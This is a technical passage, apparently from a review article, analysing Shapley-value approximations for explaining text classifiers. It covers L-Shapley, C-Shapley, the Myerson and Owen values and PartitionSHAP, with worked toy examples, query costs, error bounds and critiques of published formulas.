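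| Order $k$ | Words in the neighbourhood | L-Shapley queries per word | C-Shapley queries per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 16 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 64 | 16 |
| 5 | 11 | 1,024 | 36 |
| 10 | 21 | 1,048,576 | 121 |

At order 10, a 325-word review takes about 39,000 queries with C-Shapley and 341 million with L-Shapley. At order 1, the two methods use the same queries, because every coalition drawn from three adjacent words that includes the middle one is a run. They differ only in how they weight those queries.

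Removing an inner word from a phrase leaves a broken fragment. To find what "heartwarming" adds to "not heartwarming or", the analyst has to run the model on "not" and "or" with padding between them. Chen and colleagues say that C-Shapley for text evaluates only n-grams, which are unbroken sequences of words. This is accurate only if one also assumes that the value of a broken fragment is the sum of the values of its pieces.

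### The Myerson value

Roger Myerson introduced that assumption to game theory in 1977. In his games, players sit on a graph and can cooperate only if they are connected. A coalition that falls into separate pieces earns what the pieces earn on their own:

$$v^M(S) = \sum_{R \,\in\, \text{runs of } S} v(R).$$

When the words form a line, the pieces are the unbroken runs of words that remain in the text. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this restricted game. It requires the empty coalition to have a value of zero, so for a real model one first subtracts the output for a fully masked text.

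Chen and colleagues show that C-Shapley over the whole text equals the Myerson value if the model itself satisfies the condition that the values of separated runs add up. Then $v$ and $v^M$ are the same function, so the Myerson value is also the exact Shapley value. Otherwise, C-Shapley, the Myerson value and the exact Shapley value can all differ.

The toy model breaks the condition. With "really" masked, "not" and "good" are separate runs, worth 0 and 2, so the restricted game gives the pair a value of 2, whereas the model returns −1. The negation affects the restricted game only in the full text, where "not" and "good" are in the same unbroken run. "Really" changes the value from 2 to −1 when it is added last, which happens in a third of the orders. Its Myerson value is therefore −1, although the word has no effect on the model. "Not" also scores −1, and "good" scores 1.

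These numbers arise because an interaction between two words appears in the restricted game only when every word between them is visible, so all the words from one to the other share its effect equally. "Not", "really" and "good" each receive a third of the −3 joint effect of "not" and "good". In the film review, "heartwarming" and "or" would each receive a quarter of any joint effect of "not" and "entertaining", only because they stand between those two words.

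This makes sense in Myerson's setting, where a person who connects two others in a communication network contributes something, but the middle word in a text may only occupy a position. The values also depend on which words the graph connects. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018), a review of scores for the nodes of networks, gives one of Myerson's conditions for a fair division: adding an edge between two players must change both their values by the same amount. If we join "not" and "good" by an edge, every coalition in the toy text becomes connected and the Myerson values become the exact Shapley values. "Not" falls from −1 to −1.5 and "good" from 1 to 0.5, so both drop by 0.5, as the condition requires. "Really" returns to 0.

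The restricted game can be solved exactly with relatively few model queries. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* describes a general algorithm from 2014 that needs only the values of connected coalitions. In a line of $d$ words, these are the $d(d+1)/2$ runs of consecutive words, so a 43-word text takes 946 queries and a 325-word text takes 52,975, with no limit on the distance between words. How useful the result is for explaining the model depends on whether the model's value for separated runs together equals the sum of their individual values.

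The effects of separate runs of words often can't add up, because of how the value is measured rather than anything in the language. In their tests, Chen and colleagues used the log probability of the predicted class as the value. Suppose a two-class model gives each class 50% when the input is all padding, and "not heartwarming" and "just sucks" each raise the probability of a negative verdict to 90%. Each run adds 0.59 to the log probability, so together they should add 1.18. But the log probability can rise by only 0.69 before the probability reaches 100%. Log-odds have no such limit, so on that scale the two effects could add up, giving a probability of 98.8%.

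Whether the condition holds also depends on the model's design. Chen and colleagues' simplest text model may violate it even though it detects patterns in only three adjacent words at a time, because its next layer keeps only the strongest response from each detector. A second run of words that sets off the same detector may therefore add nothing. A transformer is even less likely to satisfy the condition, since attention can combine tokens at any distance.

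The Myerson value may still rank players much as the Shapley value does. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found similar rankings for teams of up to six AI agents, but we can learn little about long texts from such small teams.

### Where C-Shapley's weight comes from

The weight in the C-Shapley formula follows from the restricted game. If we uncover the words in random order, word $i$ joins any visible words next to it when it appears, forming a run. For this run to be exactly $U$, which has $u$ words, the other $u-1$ words must already be visible and the words just outside $U$ must still be masked. If $U$ doesn't touch the start or end of the text, there are two such masked words, one on each side.

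Only the order of these $u+2$ words matters. The $u-1$ other words of the run come first, in any order, then word $i$, then the two outside words in either order. The probability is

$$\frac{(u-1)!\;2!}{(u+2)!} = \frac{2}{(u+2)(u+1)u},$$

which is the weight that Chen and colleagues print. But a run that begins with the first word of the text has no neighbour on its left. Only one outside word has to stay masked, and the probability becomes $(u-1)!\,1!/(u+1)!$, or $1/((u+1)u)$. The run that covers the whole text has no neighbours at all, and its weight is $1/u$.

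| Position of the run | Absent neighbours | Weight | $u=1$ | $u=2$ | $u=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the text | 2 | $2/((u+2)(u+1)u)$ | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/30 |
| Touching one end | 1 | $1/((u+1)u)$ | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| The whole text | 0 | $1/u$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

*Game-theoretic Network Centrality* supports this calculation. It derives a weight for any graph by counting orders in the same way, and that weight reduces to the formulas in the table when there are two, one or no absent neighbours. The corresponding step in Chen and colleagues' proof sums over the $d-u-2$ words that are neither in the run nor next to it, which is the right count only when the run has a neighbour on each side. Using $d-u-1$ for one neighbour or $d-u$ for none gives the weights in the other rows.

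The difference is large in a short text. Applied to the whole of "not really good", the printed formula gives "good"

$$\tfrac13(2) + \tfrac1{12}(2) + \tfrac1{30}(-1) = 0.8.$$

"Not" adds −3 when it completes the full text and nothing otherwise, so it scores −3/30 = −0.1. "Really" scores 0. With the weights for the ends of the text, the scores are −1, 0 and 1. These still differ from the Myerson values because C-Shapley queries the model on "not" and "good" together, with a gap between them, instead of adding up its outputs for each word alone. "Really" therefore still scores 0, and the total is 0 instead of −1.

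An additive model should be the easiest case, because each word's score ought to equal the fixed amount it contributes. With L-Shapley it always does, since the weights sum to 1. With the printed C-Shapley weight at order 1, a word that has neighbours on both sides is in one run of one word, two runs of two and one run of three. Its weights sum to

$$\tfrac13 + \tfrac1{12} + \tfrac1{12} + \tfrac1{30} = \tfrac8{15},$$

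so it receives just over half of its true score. In the middle of a long text, the end-of-text correction doesn't change this. The missing 7/15 belongs to longer runs that order 1 leaves out. For a word with at least $k$ words on each side, the sum is

$$1 - \frac{2}{k+2} + \frac{1}{2k+3},$$

which is 0.64 at order 2 and 0.88 at order 10.

One could fix both problems by treating the neighbourhood as a complete text, as L-Shapley does, and giving the end weights to runs that touch its edge. At order 1, the weights would then be 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which sum to 1, and C-Shapley would give the same scores as L-Shapley.

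The printed weight shrinks scores by different factors, so it can change their ranking, which for many purposes is all that matters. In an additive text, the first and last words receive 5/12 of their true score at order 1 and less than half at every order. At order 10, a first word with a true effect of 1 would rank below a word in the middle with a true effect of 0.6.

This calculation is based on the August 2018 preprint. Chen and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2019, a machine-learning conference, and published their code. The conference version or the code may treat the ends of a text separately, so it is worth checking both before calling the weight an error.

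### The regression version

Chen and colleagues also estimate C-Shapley by regression, which is the method they used in their text experiments. It adapts KernelSHAP by using every unbroken run of words up to a maximum length $k$ instead of randomly drawn coalitions. Here $k$ is the length of the longest run, not the order of a neighbourhood. A text of $d$ words has about $kd$ such runs, and each takes one query.

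The experiments used four queries per word, which is enough for C-Shapley to evaluate every run of up to four consecutive words. The film review has 30 such runs, including "not heartwarming or entertaining". With the same number of queries, L-Shapley of order 1 reaches only one word to either side of "not". C-Shapley skips coalitions with gaps, so it can reach somewhat further, which should help with a model that responds to longer phrases.

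In the toy text, the scores depend on whether the longest run includes both "not" and "good". With runs of up to two words, the fit gives 0 for "not", 0 for "really" and 2 for "good", the same as L-Shapley at order 1. If we add the full text and require the formula to match its value, as KernelSHAP does, the scores are exact. The fit then leaves out only the coalition {"not", "good"}, and the formula happens to give the correct value for it.

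| Method | "not" | "really" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| L-Shapley, order 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| L-Shapley, order 2 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Myerson value | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| C-Shapley, printed weight, whole text | −0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| C-Shapley, weights corrected for the ends | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regression, runs of up to two words | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
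| Regression, runs of up to three words | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |

For an additive model whose output on pure padding is zero, the regression recovers every word's amount exactly, without the shrinkage to 8/15. If the output on padding isn't zero, the analyst should subtract it first, because the printed formula has no constant term to account for it.

The regression weights, which Chen and colleagues take from KernelSHAP, cause a problem in longer texts because they fall steeply as coalitions grow. In a 43-word text, a one-word coalition has 41 times the weight of a two-word coalition and over 10,000 times that of a four-word coalition. In KernelSHAP, the greater number of larger coalitions partly offsets this, but a text has only about as many unbroken runs of four words as single words.

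The fit therefore closely matches the values of single words and is mostly unaffected by those of longer runs. Suppose "not" and "good" are adjacent in a 43-word text, with the same values as before, and no other word has any effect. With runs of up to four words, "not" scores about −0.08 and "good" about 1.92, while their exact scores are −1.5 and 0.5. This is barely better than scoring each word alone, which gives 0 and 2.

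The experiments may not have used these weights. The printed solution of the regression is $(X^\top W X)^{-1}X^\top F$, where $X$ records which words are in each run, $W$ holds the weights and $F$ holds the model's outputs. Weighted least squares requires a second $W$, in $X^\top W F$, so following the printed formula literally would not reproduce the method. The published code would show which weights produced the C-Shapley scores.

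## How close do L-Shapley and C-Shapley come, and how did they do in tests?

L-Shapley and C-Shapley save queries by leaving out some coalitions. This causes a large error in "not really good", where "good" scores 2 instead of 0.5 at order 1. Chen and colleagues prove that the average error is small if distant words depend only weakly on each other. They also compared both methods with others on three text classifiers, but only in masking tests, which don't measure how close the scores come to the exact Shapley values.

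### Absolute mutual information

The proofs need a measure of how strongly words depend on each other. Let $X_i$ be the word at position $i$ in a randomly chosen text, and $X_V$ the words at a set of positions $V$. If they are independent, the probability of a particular combination is the product of the separate probabilities. Absolute mutual information is the average distance from that product on a log scale:

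$$I_a(X_i; X_V) = \mathbb{E}\left|\log\frac{P(X_i, X_V)}{P(X_i)\,P(X_V)}\right|.$$

Absolute mutual information is zero only if the words are independent. Ordinary mutual information is the same average without the absolute value, so positive and negative terms partly cancel. Suppose two words each occur in half of all texts, and 60% of texts contain either both or neither. Their mutual information is only 0.02, but their absolute mutual information is 0.20. The absolute version is needed because an error of +1 in one text doesn't make up for an error of −1 in another.

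The conditional version, $I_a(X_i; X_V \mid X_U)$, measures the dependence that remains once we know the words at positions $U$.

### The two error bounds

For Theorem 1, take a set of words $B$ that contains word $i$ and lies inside its neighbourhood of order $k$. The simplest choice is the whole neighbourhood. Let $Y$ be the label, drawn according to the model's own probabilities. Suppose that for every set $U$ of other words in $B$, and every set $V$ of words outside $B$,

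$$I_a(X_i; X_V \mid X_U) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad I_a(X_i; X_V \mid X_U, Y) \le \varepsilon.$$

In words, distant words reveal almost nothing about word $i$ beyond what the known nearby words reveal, whether or not we also know the label. The expected error of L-Shapley is then at most $4\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\hat\phi_i^{\,k} - \phi_i\bigr| \le 4\varepsilon.$$

This is an average over texts, so the error in a particular text can be larger.

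The proof compares the two scores one coalition at a time. Suppose we uncover the whole text in random order. Just before word $i$ appears, some words $U$ from $B$ and some distant words $V$ are visible. The exact Shapley value averages what word $i$ adds to $U$ and $V$ together, while L-Shapley, if $B$ is the whole neighbourhood, averages what it adds to $U$ alone. The words of $B$ appear in random order among themselves, so each $U$ has the same total weight in both calculations. The error therefore can't exceed the average absolute difference between the two marginal contributions.

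The value function in the proof is the expected log probability of the label given the visible words. With Bayes' rule, the difference between the two contributions becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_Y\left[\log\frac{P(X_i \mid X_U, X_V, Y)}{P(X_i \mid X_U, Y)} - \log\frac{P(X_i \mid X_U, X_V)}{P(X_i \mid X_U)}\right].$$

The first logarithm measures how much learning the distant words changes the probability of word $i$ when we already know the label. The second measures the same change when we don't know the label. Their average sizes are the two absolute mutual informations in the assumption, each at most $\varepsilon$, so the expected error is at most $2\varepsilon$. If $B$ is smaller than the neighbourhood, the L-Shapley score and the exact value are each within $2\varepsilon$ of a score computed from $B$ alone, so they are within $4\varepsilon$ of each other.

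Theorem 2 gives a bound of $6\varepsilon$ for C-Shapley. It also assumes that word $i$ is nearly independent of everything beyond the gap on either side, given the other words in an unbroken run around it, again with and without the label. Chen and colleagues use this to argue that C-Shapley and L-Shapley differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, and add this to the $4\varepsilon$ from Theorem 1.

That step needs weights that sum to 1, but the C-Shapley weights printed in the 2018 preprint do not. Suppose one word in the middle of a long text determines the label and all the others are random noise. Then $\varepsilon$ is 0 and C-Shapley should be exact, but at order 1 the printed formula gives the word only 8/15 of its score. The proof does work if $B$ is the whole neighbourhood and the weights treat that neighbourhood as a complete text.

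### How small can ε be?

The condition that includes the label covers interactions inside the model. Suppose each text has "not" or "really" near the start and "good" or "bad" near the end, each chosen by a coin toss. The model labels "really good" and "not bad" as positive and the other two combinations as negative. The two words are independent, but once we know the label, either one determines the other, so their absolute mutual information given the label is 0.69. Neither word alone changes the probability of the label, so L-Shapley gives both a score of 0 if they are out of each other's range, while their exact scores are 0.35 each.

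The condition without the label is harder to meet in ordinary reviews. "Dull" and "tedious" both suggest a bad film, so they tend to occur in the same reviews even when they are hundreds of words apart. In a two-class task, if word $i$ is independent of the distant words once we know the label, then

$$P(x_i, x_V) - P(x_i)P(x_V) = q(1-q)\,\bigl[P(x_i \mid +) - P(x_i \mid -)\bigr]\bigl[P(x_V \mid +) - P(x_V \mid -)\bigr],$$

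where $q$ is the share of positive texts. This is zero for all words only if word $i$ carries no information about the label or the distant words carry none. So for a word that is informative by itself, $\varepsilon$ can be zero only if everything outside its neighbourhood is uninformative. That is implausible for a 325-word review and a neighbourhood of three words.

Overlapping evidence of this kind causes errors when the value is a log probability, as it was in Chen and colleagues' experiments. For example, two distant words might each raise the probability of a negative verdict from 50% to 90%, and together raise it to 98.8%. Each word's exact Shapley value is then 0.34, but L-Shapley gives each 0.59. L-Shapley would be exact in this example if the value were the log-odds.

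*L-Shapley and C-Shapley* describes its theorems as applying to models with a Markovian structure, in which a word depends on the rest of the text only through its neighbours, but their assumption is stricter. Because $U$ can be empty, word $i$ must be nearly independent of distant words even when we know none of its neighbours. Imagine texts made of two equally common words, in which each word repeats the previous one 90% of the time. If we know both neighbours of a word, the rest of the text tells us nothing more about it. If we know neither, the word two steps away still matches it 82% of the time, and $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.59 at order 1. The bound of $4\varepsilon$ is then at least 2.4, which is useless in a balanced two-class task, where all the exact scores add up to at most 0.69.

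Chen and colleagues don't estimate $\varepsilon$ for any of their data sets. Doing so would be hard, since $\varepsilon$ has to cover every combination of nearby and distant words.

Ordinary sentences also give reasons to expect long-range effects:

- In "I don't think anyone in the audience found it funny", the negation is eight words away from "funny". L-Shapley would need order 8 to connect them, at 65,536 queries per word in a long text. C-Shapley would need 81.
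- In "Superb acting and lovely photography, but the plot makes no sense", "but" tells the reader to give less weight to "superb", five words earlier.
- In "Her last film was wonderful. I wish I could say that about this one", the praise belongs to a different film. A reader needs "that" and "this one", six or more words later, to work this out.

These cases cause errors only if the model being explained responds to the distant words. If a classifier treats "funny" as praise regardless of what comes before it, ignoring the negation doesn't make L-Shapley less accurate.

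### The theorems don't cover padding

The proof uses Bayes' rule, so $v(S)$ must come from a real conditional distribution, meaning the model's prediction averaged over the texts that could plausibly contain the visible words. In the experiments, Chen and colleagues instead replaced masked words with padding, and the model's output on the padded text may not match any such average.

When padding replaces masked words, L-Shapley can be wrong even if $\varepsilon$ is zero. Suppose every review in a collection ends with the same sign-off. A word that never varies is independent of everything, so it adds nothing to $\varepsilon$. Under a real conditional distribution, masking it also changes nothing, because the missing word is always the same. But the model was never trained on a review without the sign-off and may behave oddly when padding replaces it. If "good" adds 2 with the sign-off and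 only 0.5 without it, its exact Shapley value under padding is 1.25. If "good" is far from the sign-off, L-Shapley scores it with the sign-off masked and gives it 0.5.

The choice of replacement for missing inputs can change Shapley values a great deal. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that different ways of applying the Shapley value to a model give very different results, and that some give a nonzero score to an input the model never uses. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) reports that, in an experiment on credit data, replacing missing inputs with zeros or averages usually produced scores that conflicted with those from every other method tested. The experiment used tabular data, but padding for text is also a fixed replacement.

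Analysts could get closer to the theorems' assumptions by using a language model to draw replacements based on the remaining words. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) draws replacements this way to explain the transformers BERT and RoBERTa. But with ten draws per coalition, L-Shapley of order 1 would need 40 queries per word instead of four.

Another, smaller difference from the theorems is that the experiments use only the log probability of the predicted class, while the bounds are for an average over all classes, weighted by the model's probabilities.

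### The 2018 text experiments

Chen and colleagues tested three kinds of neural network that were common for text at the time, none of them a transformer. Two were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which detect short local patterns, one in words and the other in characters. The third was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text in sequence, both forward and backward, and keeps information from earlier steps in an internal memory.

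| Data set | Classes | Model | Accuracy | Average words | Average queries at four per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 2 | Word CNN | 90.1% | 325.6 | 1,302 |
| AG News | 4 | Character CNN | 90.09% | 43.3 | 173 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 10 | LSTM | 70.84% | 108.4 | 434 |

Every method had a limit of four queries per word. Chen and colleagues state that this kept the total below 1,000, but at that rate an IMDB review of average length would need about 1,300. The limit restricted L-Shapley to order 1 and C-Shapley to runs of up to four words.

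The researchers compared L-Shapley and C-Shapley with KernelSHAP, LIME and SampleShapley, their name for the estimator that averages over random orders. For 1,000 test texts per data set, they ranked the words by score, replaced a growing percentage of them with padding, starting with the highest-scoring, and recorded the average log-odds of the class the model had originally predicted.

On IMDB, L-Shapley did best, with LIME, KernelSHAP and C-Shapley slightly behind. On AG News, L-Shapley and C-Shapley both beat the other methods. On Yahoo, C-Shapley did best by a large margin and LIME came second, while L-Shapley, KernelSHAP and SampleShapley did poorly. Chen and colleagues plot these results as curves without giving the numbers, so the exact differences are hard to determine.

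They suggest that L-Shapley, KernelSHAP and SampleShapley did poorly on Yahoo because the LSTM responds to relatively long phrases. This explains L-Shapley's result well, since its window covered only one word to each side. It is a weaker explanation for KernelSHAP and SampleShapley, which use coalitions from the whole text. Their problem is more likely the noise that comes with so few queries.

The results show that short fragments can be useful for ranking words. L-Shapley never ran the model on more than three real words at a time, yet on IMDB its ranking best identified the words whose removal changed the model's prediction for a full review. But C-Shapley's large lead comes from one data set and one model, and it may not hold for others.

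### Why a larger fall doesn't mean a smaller error

Mosca and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues' work as an example of using knowledge about the data and model to make Shapley estimates both faster and more accurate. The experiments support the accuracy claim only indirectly, because a masking test uses only the ranking of the words. Multiplying every score by ten would make the approximation error much larger without changing the test result.

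Exact Shapley values don't always do best in a masking test. Suppose two words repeat the same clue, so that either one raises the log-odds by 4 and having both adds nothing more. A third word adds 1.5. The exact Shapley values are 2, 2 and 1.5. Masking either of the top two words doesn't lower the log-odds, because the other still provides the clue. The leave-one-out scores are 0, 0 and 1.5, so the third word ranks first, and masking it lowers the log-odds by 1.5.

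When only one word is masked, no method can beat leave-one-out, because its top word is the one whose removal lowers the output most. But its scores in this example add up to 1.5 instead of 5.5. Masking the two words with the highest exact Shapley values lowers the output by 4, compared with 1.5 for leave-one-out's top two.

LIME came second on Yahoo, ranking words better than two methods designed to estimate Shapley values, although its own coefficients are generally not Shapley values. So C-Shapley beating KernelSHAP in this test doesn't show that its scores were closer to the exact values.

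Later comparisons of this kind have the same limitation. Masking tests of HEDGE, a method that divides a text into phrases, also included L-Shapley and C-Shapley. The 2019 conference version of Chen and colleagues' paper also reports a human evaluation, but people can't see how far a score is from its exact Shapley value.

### Measuring the error directly

We can measure approximation error only on texts short enough to compute the exact values. Chen and colleagues computed them for their nine-word film review and show them next to each method's estimates, but only as shades of colour. One example also can't establish a typical error.

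A larger test would have been practical. The paper reports that about a thousand queries took less than a second on the hardware used. At that speed, evaluating all 32,768 coalitions of a 15-word text would take about half a minute, and a thousand such texts would take about nine hours.

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) reports such a test with documents instead of words as the players. It plots each method's mean absolute error, the average distance from the exact scores, against the amount of computation used. The average Shapley value was 1.084, so an error of 0.2 was roughly 20% of the average. For the same amount of computation, sampling methods such as KernelSHAP had larger errors than a method that first grouped similar documents.

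Plotting error against cost is especially useful for L-Shapley because its error doesn't shrink with more sampling. If L-Shapley is wrong by $b$ for some word, and that word's marginal contributions have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across random orders, then averaging over $n$ orders gives a smaller typical error once

$$n > (\sigma/b)^2.$$

With $b = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, random orders overtake L-Shapley after 25 orders, or about 25 queries per word. At the four queries per word that Chen and colleagues allowed, L-Shapley would still be well ahead. In "not really good", $b$ and $\sigma$ are both 1.5 for "not", so random orders are ahead from the second order. Finding the point where one method overtakes the other requires comparing them at more than one budget.

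*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) compares L-Shapley and other methods with exact values, using the same number of model calls for each method. The paper studies graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules, so the sizes of the errors may not carry over to text. But its theory helps explain when L-Shapley should work.

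In these networks, each layer passes information only between connected nodes. After $\ell$ layers, the result for a node depends only on nodes within $\ell$ steps, which are called its receptive field. If the network then adds up the results for all the nodes, or combines them with another linear formula, the interaction term for any set of nodes that doesn't fit inside a single receptive field is exactly zero. For one molecule with 30 atoms, this reduced the model calls needed for exact scores from about a billion to 7,693.

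The same reasoning applies to a simple word CNN. If each detector covers three adjacent words and the model adds up the responses, a word can interact only with words up to two steps away. L-Shapley of order 2 would then be exact and would need 16 queries per word. But the actual IMDB model doesn't simply add up the responses, and its later layers can create interactions between distant words. Muschalik and colleagues likewise found that interactions spread beyond the receptive fields when the final stage of a network is a deep network.

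This gives a more practical check than estimating $\varepsilon$, because we can read a model's receptive field from its design. Most transformers fail the check, because attention allows interactions between words at any distance.

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, keep distant words in the text instead of masking them. They move a window of fixed width along a language-model prompt, compute Shapley values for the units inside the window while leaving everything outside it visible, and average each unit's scores over all the windows that contain it. A window of one unit gives leave-one-out scores, and a window as wide as the text gives the exact Shapley values. They prove that the method keeps the null-player property but can violate efficiency and symmetry.

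In the toy text, a window of two words gives −3 for "not", 0 for "really" and −1 for "good", while L-Shapley of order 1 gives 0, 0 and 2. "Not" and "good" never share a window, so each is always visible when the window method scores the other, and the method includes their full joint effect of −3 in each word's score. L-Shapley includes none of it because it always masks the other word. The exact scores, −1.5 for "not" and 0.5 for "good", are halfway between the two methods' scores.

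## How can a phrase or a sentence be given its own score?

L-Shapley and C-Shapley use a word's neighbours to compute its score, but they don't score phrases. The other way to answer Mosca and colleagues' objection is to treat a whole phrase or sentence as a single player. The methods below group the words before querying the model, usually by grammar or punctuation.

### A phrase as one player

An analyst can score phrases by dividing a text into them and always masking or restoring each phrase as a whole. The Shapley formula then applies to phrases instead of words, and computing it takes far fewer queries. For example, a review of 15 sentences has only 32,768 coalitions of sentences, so the analyst can compute each sentence's Shapley value exactly.

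In "not really good", every phrase's score equals the sum of its words' scores, but this isn't true in general. A counterexample is the text "far from perfect" with a toy model whose log-odds are −3 when all three words are visible and 0 otherwise. A real model would probably also respond to "perfect" by itself, but this would only add a fixed amount to the score of "perfect".

The Shapley value divides the effect equally, so each word scores −1 and the two words of "far from" together score −2. If we treat "far from" as one player, the game has only two players, and neither has any effect without the other, so each scores −1.5.

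The same happens with any three words $a_1$, $a_2$ and $b$ that produce an effect $w$ only together. The word scores for the phrase "$a_1 a_2$" add up to $2w/3$, but the phrase scored as one player gets $w/2$. The gap widens as the phrase gets longer. If the effect occurs only when all ten words of a phrase and one outside word are present, the ten word scores add up to $10w/11$, but the phrase scored as one player still gets $w/2$.

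The interaction terms $m(T)$ show when the two calculations differ. For a phrase $P$, with every other word still a separate player, they are

$$\underbrace{\sum_{T \cap P \neq \emptyset} \frac{m(T)}{1+|T \setminus P|}}_{\text{phrase as one player}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\sum_{T \cap P \neq \emptyset} \frac{|T \cap P|}{|T|}\,m(T)}_{\text{sum of word scores}}.$$

A term contributes equally to both sums if all its words or only one of them is in the phrase. The sums can differ only when at least two words in the phrase interact with at least one word outside it. An interaction between just two words never causes a difference, which is why there couldn't be one in "not really good".

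Both answers are correct, but for different games. Naudot and colleagues warn that changing the groups changes the game, so scores from different groupings are not directly comparable. They also point out that a group can score highly either because its members have a strong joint effect or because several of them matter individually. We can't tell which from the phrase score alone, just as we couldn't tell the two toy models apart from their identical word scores.

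### The Owen value

An analyst may want scores for both a phrase and its words, with the word scores adding up to the phrase score. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen published in 1977, provides both by applying the Shapley value twice. It first divides the total among the groups, then divides each group's share among its members. "Far from" keeps its $w/2$, and "far" and "from" get $w/4$ each.

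Suppose the words form $m$ groups, and word $i$ belongs to group $G$, which has $g$ words. Let $H$ be a set of other groups, $Q_H$ all the words in those groups, and $K$ a set of other words from $G$. The Owen value is

$$\omega_i = \sum_{H}\;\sum_{K \subseteq G\setminus\{i\}} \underbrace{\frac{|H|!\,(m-|H|-1)!}{m!}}_{\text{between groups}}\;\underbrace{\frac{|K|!\,(g-|K|-1)!}{g!}}_{\text{within the group}}\bigl[v(Q_H\cup K\cup\{i\})-v(Q_H\cup K)\bigr].$$

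Each fraction is an ordinary Shapley weight, one for the groups and one for the words inside $G$. The formula amounts to uncovering the words in random order, with the rule that once a group has started to appear, all its words must appear before the next group starts. For "far from perfect", this rule excludes the two orders in which "perfect" comes between the other words:

| Order of uncovering | "far" adds | "from" adds | "perfect" adds |
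|---|---|---|---|
| far, from, perfect | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| from, far, perfect | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| perfect, far, from | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| perfect, from, far | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **−0.75** | **−0.75** | **−1.5** |

The rule also reduces the number of queries, because only one group at a time can be partly visible. A 20-word text has about a million coalitions, but if it divides into four five-word phrases, the Owen value needs only 976.

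A phrase's total score depends only on coalitions in which every phrase is either complete or absent. Strange fragments, such as half of an idiom surrounded by padding, can affect how that score is divided among the phrase's words, but not the score itself. This is an advantage over adding up ordinary word scores, which depend on many such fragments.

The Owen value still satisfies efficiency and gives a score of zero to a word that never changes the output. It does not preserve symmetry between words in different groups. In the toy model, the three words are interchangeable, yet "perfect" scores twice as much as "far" because it is in a group by itself.

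*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) replaces two of the Shapley properties with group versions. Words that contribute equally must get the same score only if they are in the same group, and a word must score zero only if its whole group has no effect. The paper presents the Owen value as the only rule that satisfies these two conditions together with efficiency and additivity across games. But the conditions as printed also allow a cruder rule that divides each group's score equally among its words. If "not really" is a group in "not really good", the Owen value gives "really" a score of 0, while equal division gives it −0.75.

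### PartitionSHAP

PartitionSHAP, a method in the SHAP software library, extends the Owen value to groups within groups. Game theorists also call this nested version the Winter value. PartitionSHAP arranges the tokens in a binary tree, where each branching point joins two neighbouring blocks of text, until one block covers the whole text.

PartitionSHAP and KernelSHAP estimate different quantities, although Mosca and colleagues describe PartitionSHAP as a faster version of KernelSHAP. With enough queries, KernelSHAP arrives at the Shapley values and PartitionSHAP at the nested Owen values for its tree. According to SHAP's documentation, the two agree for linear models. They also agree if no interaction involves more than two words, because every tree splits a pair's effect equally between the two words.

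The documentation gives only a short description of the method. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write out the recursion for a binary tree, which they had not found in the published literature. Let $T$ be a block and $Q$ the text that is already visible around it. If $T$ splits into $T_1$, which contains token $i$, and $T_2$, then

$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1).$$

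The token's score is an average over two situations, one with the other half of the block masked and one with it visible. If the method doesn't split $T$ further, each token in $T$ gets an equal share of $v(Q\cup T)-v(Q)$. The calculation starts with the whole text as $T$ and nothing visible around it.

The source code, SHAP's *_partition.py*, carries this out as follows:

1. Query the model on the fully masked text and on the full text. The difference is the score of the whole text.
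2. Split the text into its two main blocks and query the model on each block alone.
3. Compute what each block adds when the other is masked and when it is visible, and give each of these two effects half the weight.
4. Choose the block and context with the largest weighted effect, and split that block in the same way, with two more queries.
5. Continue until every block is a single token or the queries run out.

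In "not really good", we can treat "not really" as one block and "good" as the other. The full text has a value of −1, "not really" alone has a value of 0, and "good" alone has a value of 2. Adding "not really" changes the value by 0 when "good" is masked and by −3 when it is visible, so the block's score is the average, −1.5. Adding "good" changes the value by 2 when "not really" is masked and by −1 when it is visible, so its score is 0.5.

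The largest weighted effect is that of "not really" when "good" is visible, so the method splits this block next. It queries "not good" and "really good", whose values are −1 and 2. When "good" is visible, "not" therefore accounts for the whole effect and "really" for none of it. After six queries, the scores are −1.5 for "not", 0 for "really" and 0.5 for "good", which are also the Shapley values.

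### The number of queries

Each split creates four further calculations, because there are two blocks and each has two contexts. If the tree is perfectly balanced and has $D$ levels of splits, it has $d = 2^D$ tokens, and the complete calculation takes

$$2+\sum_{\ell=0}^{D-1}2\cdot4^\ell = 2+\frac{2(4^D-1)}{3}=\frac{2d^2+4}{3}$$

queries. The closed formula that Rashid and colleagues print has $D-1$ in place of $D$, which doesn't follow from their own recurrence and understates the cost about fourfold. Their conclusion that the cost grows in proportion to $4^D$ is still right.

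The quadratic cost that the documentation advertises applies only to balanced trees. In a chain-shaped tree, which splits off one word at a time, the method needs every one of the $2^d$ coalitions:

| Tokens | Queries, balanced tree | Queries, chain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 44 | 256 |
| 16 | 172 | 65,536 |
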